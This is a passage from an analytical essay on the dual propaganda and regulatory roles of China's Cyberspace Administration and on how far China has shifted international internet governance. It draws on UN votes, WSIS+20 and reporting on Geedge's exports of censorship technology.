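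The answer also depends on local offices. Creemers said that the central agency mainly sets rules and decides the most important cases, while local cyberspace offices do most of the enforcement, with very uneven competence. *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, by Zhang, Xu and Liu, describes a county office in eastern China that was short of both technology and power. A lawyer told Quartz, in an article that Attrill and Fritz cite, that no single body in the United States or the European Union had authority comparable to the CAC's. This can easily mislead American or European readers, because it is true of the CAC's formal authority and its authority in Beijing, but much less true of its authority in a county town.

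### Whether the two roles are merging

Zhuang's 2026 article is the best recent evidence of how the agency's leadership sees its work. Zhuang writes that governance has expanded from information to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents, and that officials who once managed mainly content now also manage behaviour and the companies and people responsible. More than 1,300 generative AI services have registered, with over five billion user accounts in total, which would be an average of four or five for each of China's 1.125 billion internet users.

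The same article discusses propaganda work at length. Zhuang counts more than a hundred major online publicity campaigns a year. He praises one production, *Zhisheng*, which was made with the military's political department and the state broadcaster and drew almost eight billion views. The article's section on "mainstream" opinion comes before those on law and technology.

Zhuang discusses recommendation algorithms and large models in his sections on publicity and technology. In the first, he describes them as new channels that make the party's messages more interactive and raise the standard those messages must meet. In the second, he treats them as sources of risk because they can spread false information and trap users in "information cocoons". He also wants platforms to keep improving how they distribute traffic and to do more to spread "positive energy", the party's phrase for uplifting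 content. An official with both jobs can ask a platform to change its algorithm to protect users and also to promote the party's message.

Regulation has become a large part of the CAC's work without displacing propaganda, so the brief's reading is incomplete. If Attrill and Fritz mean that publicity is the agency's main business, the privacy cases, data export rules and AI safety assessments are evidence against them, although most of the AI rules came after they wrote. The evidence since 2021 does support the claim that the party's concern with public opinion shapes how the agency regulates, if that is what they mean. The registration test for algorithms is the clearest example, and the ban on subversive content now extends to AI companions.

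Published sources don't show how much of the CAC's work is propaganda and how much is regulation, but a few unpublished documents would answer most of the question. Chinese agencies normally have a "three determinations" document, which sets out their duties, structure and staffing. The CAC's would show how many people work on publicity and how many on data or algorithms, and its budget would show how much it spends on each. The full DiDi decision would show which law the agency relied on and what it considered a threat to national security.

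The records of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission would be even more revealing. Under the review rules, the Commission has the final say in cybersecurity reviews, but by August 2022 Horsley had found no public report of any of its meetings. If the records showed the Commission overruling the CAC's lawyers, or the Propaganda Department deciding which AI services could register, the agency's legal procedures would matter much less than they appear to. If they showed the Commission mostly approving what the CAC's specialists proposed, foreign governments that deal with the agency on privacy or AI safety would have good reason to treat it as a regulator, though one that belongs to a political party.

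## Is the world coming to agree with China on internet governance?

Much of Beijing's case for changing the internet's rules is about fairness between countries, and a government can accept that part without wanting to censor anyone. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the latest full version in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which the Chinese delegation submitted to a UN cybersecurity meeting in July. The ministry extends Xi's principle that each country may choose its own path to cover AI products, and adds that no country should have to take sides. It still wants governments to lead and asks for more help for developing countries. It objects to private companies governing in place of states and to any country imposing its rules on others.

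The ministry does not name the United States, but its complaint is mostly about American power, as *Cyber Sovereignty* (Hulvey 2022) explains. ICANN worked for years under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, until the Obama administration ended it, and American companies run the largest social networks. Many governments still fear that the US government could use these institutions to gather intelligence or cut off connections.

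China's remedy is a multilateral model in which each government has one vote. Tonga would have as much say as the United States, as it does in the UN General Assembly. This is fair to states, but not obviously fair to their people, because a government that silences its critics would still vote on their behalf. The ministry's paper does not mention human rights.

The paper also introduces "digital sovereignty", which the ministry presented as a successor to cyber sovereignty in *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). Experts quoted in China Daily's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) said digital sovereignty could help narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. It would also suit Chinese companies, since countries free to choose their own AI products could choose Chinese ones.

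### Votes at the 2012 treaty conference

The best evidence that these arguments win votes comes from a conference in December 2012, where governments revised a treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Delegates had expected to discuss matters such as mobile roaming charges, but argued about the internet instead. China, Russia and several Arab governments wanted a larger role for states, while the United States wanted to keep the ITU out of internet governance.

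Hulvey, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania, used the conference to test a theory about framing, which means stressing one consideration so that people judge an issue by it. China framed the treaty as a matter of sovereignty, while the United States framed it as a threat to free markets and free expression. Hulvey modelled statistically which countries backed the revised treaty. Her main measure was how far each government's UN voting record differed from that of the United States. Her controls included trade with China, defence agreements with the United States and technical capacity.

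By her count, 89 countries backed the treaty and 55 opposed it. She also divided the countries into three groups by their UN voting records, but her figures for the groups include only 53 of the 55 opponents.

| Voting record at the UN | For the treaty | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the United States ("liberal") | 7 | 42 |
| In between ("independent") | 35 | 9 |
| Far from the United States ("statist") | 47 | 2 |

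The countries between the two camps gave China's side its majority. Trade dependence on China and defence ties to the United States made little difference, and Hulvey concludes that ideas mattered more than pressure.

Countries with more Chinese digital projects were more likely to back the treaty. China may have bought some support, but the link may only mean that friendly governments later got more projects. At least some of the projects must have come after the vote, because Hulvey used ASPI's records to count projects under the Digital Silk Road, and China announced the wider Belt and Road Initiative only in 2013.

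Hulvey also read the conference records to see how delegates responded to each side, focusing on a dispute about the treaty's preamble. The United States wanted governments to promise to respect their human rights obligations when carrying out the treaty. China replied that states had rights too, including sovereignty, development and access to networks. Sweden objected that human rights belong to individuals.

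The African Group then offered a compromise based on China's idea, which recognized the right of all member states to international telecommunication services. A version of it passed by 77 votes to 33, with eight abstentions.

Hulvey takes the vote as evidence that sovereignty is a more attractive argument than liberalism. She shows convincingly who voted with China, but not why. Nobody can know how these governments would have voted without China's speeches, and many may have decided before they arrived. Botswana's delegate argued that a state could not offer its citizens online education or health services unless it had access to networks itself. The adopted sentence promises that access and does not mention control of content, so a government could have voted for it only because it wanted better connections.

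Her grouping is also rough. It puts Russia, as of 2012, among the liberal countries with Denmark and Switzerland.

The timing of these votes is a bigger problem for Attrill and Fritz's argument than for Hulvey's. In December 2012 the future CAC was still a small office inside the external propaganda bureaucracy, and the first World Internet Conference was almost two years away, so neither the reorganized agency nor its conference can have won these votes. Hulvey traces the appeal of sovereignty to older complaints by former colonies and other developing countries about unequal international institutions. China may have been drawing on an existing consensus, at least among those countries, rather than building a new one.

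### How much China can change

Chen and Gao (2024), in *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, are more sceptical about China's influence. They studied official documents and other material published between 2010 and 2023, and interviewed Chinese officials and experts in July 2023. They find that China promotes sovereignty, multilateral rule-making, and a balance between security and development. It promotes these mainly through meetings and incentives, such as infrastructure and technical help, and seldom threatens penalties. The European Union, by contrast, can fine a company up to 4% of its global turnover for breaking its privacy law, which gives foreign firms a strong reason to follow European rules.

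Chen and Gao conclude that China's ambition and capability to fundamentally change global internet governance "remain modest". Their evidence on capability is good. China and its partners never persuaded most Western governments to support their UN code of conduct. China has signed many memorandums on technical standards, but critics call them largely ceremonial. An official at China's industry ministry told Chen and Gao that the country was still learning the rules of the ITU and had a long way to go.

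The argument that China's ambitions are modest is weaker. It relies heavily on China's preference for working through existing bodies, above all the UN. Hulvey draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same preference, that China is trying to change these institutions from within. She is more persuasive on this point, because a country that wants governments to have the final say does not need to replace the UN, where they already have it.

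Chen and Gao's most useful addition is their attention to companies, which Attrill and Fritz mostly leave out. Technical standards determine how networks operate, and companies do much of the writing. In 2019 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, proposed a new internet protocol at the ITU, where governments lead. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers and companies lead, was already discussing the existing protocol's problems.

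But Chinese companies have also become very active in the industry-led bodies. Huawei and its subsidiary Futurewei sent 72 people to an IETF meeting in March 2021, more than Cisco (62), Google (32) or Apple (10).

These companies are not entirely free to disagree with Beijing. In 2016 Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, supported a 5G standard proposed by the American company Qualcomm over Huawei's. When the vote became a public controversy in China two years later, critics called Lenovo a traitor, and its founder had to issue a statement saying that Chinese companies should be united. But industry-led bodies usually decide by consensus, so a large delegation cannot simply outvote everyone else. And a company that spends years working in the IETF has some interest in keeping that body important.

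### The World Internet Conference since 2022

In 2022 China turned the World Internet Conference into an international organization based in Beijing. Chen and Gao report that it had 110 members from 23 countries and regions by June 2023, so most members cannot be national governments. Its membership is therefore rather multistakeholder, although the organization is meant to promote rule-making by states.

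*A Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace*, the World Internet Conference's report for the tenth anniversary of Xi's 2015 speech, takes a generous view of the organization's success. It describes his vision as having grown from a Chinese initiative into "an international consensus". Its evidence includes reports by UN experts, declarations by the BRICS countries and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the European Union's talk of "technological sovereignty".

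These examples concern different issues. European officials who talk about technological sovereignty usually mean depending less on foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones.

The conference has grown. About 1,800 people from 138 countries and regions attended the November 2026 summit, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026), compared with about a thousand in 2014. China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke at the opening, as did a UN under-secretary-general. Yolanda Díaz, Spain's second deputy prime minister, praised the summit, saying that it "showcases a way of common governance". In the conference's early years, Western governments had mostly sent junior people.

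All these figures come from Chinese state media, and attending a conference does not imply agreement with its hosts. Ministerial-level officials came from nearly 20 countries, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026), so most of the 138 countries and regions apparently sent nobody of that rank to the ministerial meeting. Díaz's other reported remarks were about making AI open and inclusive. Spain belongs to the European Union, which had defended the multistakeholder model at the UN less than a year earlier.

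The subject of the conference has changed too. Its main new document in 2026 was a set of 18 proposals on open AI, and neither state media report mentions internet sovereignty. Xinhua's example of China's usefulness abroad was Sunflower, an AI system that gives Ugandan farmers advice in local languages. Its developer built it on Qwen, a free model from Alibaba, for reasons unrelated to internet governance: Qwen was cheaper, easier to adapt and better at Ugandan languages.

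### What the UN decided in 2025

What governments sign on internet governance is a better test than their attendance in Wuzhen. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly finished its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* confirms that members adopted the result by consensus on 17 December.

In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments agreed that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". They also gave permanent status to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss the internet on roughly equal terms.

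The wording of the 2025 document is less favourable to Beijing than that of the United Nations review of 2015. In the 2015 review, governments described the management of the internet as including "multilateral, transparent, democratic and multi-stakeholder processes". China still uses the first three adjectives in its 2026 position paper. The internet governance section of the 2025 document omits the phrase but keeps a reference to "enhanced cooperation", a term from the 2005 summit that some governments hope to use to give states a larger role.

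China and many developing countries had wanted more. The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries that negotiates together with Beijing, had asked the review to "fully preserve the intergovernmental nature" of the summit process. According to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, a commentary on the talks, some governments also wanted a separate track inside the forum where they could negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the forum thought this would destroy its character. The compromise was a dialogue among governments that everyone else may join. The Group of 77 and China later complained that governments had gained no enhanced role.

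The commentator on CircleID also counted references to stakeholders and the multistakeholder approach. There were 22 in the 2005 agreement, 19 in 2015 and 51 in 2025. The documents differ in length, but references per paragraph still more than doubled over the twenty years.

Such references commit governments to little, however. Governments excluded companies and campaigners from the room where they negotiated the final text, and the forum they made permanent is for discussion and has no power to make rules. They finished without settling its long-term funding.

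The coalition that won the 2012 vote did not simply disappear either. Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that campaigns for human rights online, reported that Group of 77 members complained of a "governance deficit", in which governments and companies in richer countries increasingly make decisions that affect poorer ones. This is close to Beijing's own argument. Yet Kamau reported from Nairobi, in *U.N. General Assembly Adopts WSIS+20; ICANN Highlights the Role of Collaboration*, that African governments welcomed the outcome. The two positions are compatible if these governments mainly want a larger part in decisions, since a permanent forum gives them a place to ask for it.

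China has done better on security. It had called for a permanent UN process on cybersecurity, and in July 2026 one held its first full meeting, where China presented its position paper. A UN convention against cybercrime also opened for signature in October 2025. But governments already expected to lead on these subjects. In the 2015 review, they recognized their "leading role" in cybersecurity matters relating to national security, and they also endorsed multistakeholder processes for the internet. Governments can agree to negotiate about cyberattacks without agreeing that states should run the domain name system.

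### Selling censorship abroad

The evidence so far covers what governments say and sign, but a government could defend the multistakeholder model at the UN and still buy Chinese censorship equipment, or copy a Chinese law, for use at home. Attrill and Fritz say Chinese-style censorship is spreading in Africa, but their support is thin for a claim about a whole continent. They rely on a single, old article, published in 2017 by Freedom House, an American organization that monitors democracy.

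Much stronger evidence of sales appeared in September 2025, when internal files leaked from Geedge Networks. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, founded the Chinese company in 2018. Journalists from several countries examined the files with Amnesty International and technical researchers. *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies* (Baumann, 2025) lists Myanmar, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia among Geedge's foreign clients. Only Ethiopia is in Africa, so the leak supports the claim about Africa for just one country.

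Besides blocking listed websites, the product lets security agencies search for people who use virtual private networks, which hide traffic from censors, and then write new rules to block or monitor them, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*. Geedge tests its systems in Chinese regions such as Xinjiang. Foreign governments that have installed the platform can receive features developed there through software updates.

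It is harder to say whether the equipment makes these governments more repressive, because all of them already had long records of censorship and surveillance, as the Jamestown Foundation notes. In Pakistan, Geedge took over from Sandvine, a Western supplier, in 2023 and reused some of its equipment, according to a summary of the leak by Lantern (2025). If so, Pakistan already wanted a national filter before it turned to a Chinese supplier.

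The client list alone does not show whether the technology increased censorship or whether governments that already intended to censor more chose to buy it. A good test would compare how censorship changed after each purchase with how it changed in similar countries that bought from someone else or bought nothing.

The evidence that other countries have copied China's laws is weaker still. Two countries may pass similar laws because they have similar fears, or China may be the one borrowing, as Russia's earlier data storage rule suggests. Chen and Gao also find a notable overlap between China's data rules and the European Union's. Shared wording, or drafters who had trained in China, would be stronger evidence of copying. The full Chinese system would also be difficult to copy. Hulvey points out that China built its network around state control early and developed large domestic internet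 companies, which few other countries did.

What technology a government buys is also weak evidence of its views on international rules. Pakistan's use of products from Sandvine, a Western company, does not show that it has adopted Western views of the internet.

The Geedge sales conflict in one respect with the principle that Beijing promotes, because a government that buys the system to control its citizens also gives a Chinese company some control over its network. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Geedge employees in China manage clients' systems remotely, and that the company shared data about those countries' internet users with students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
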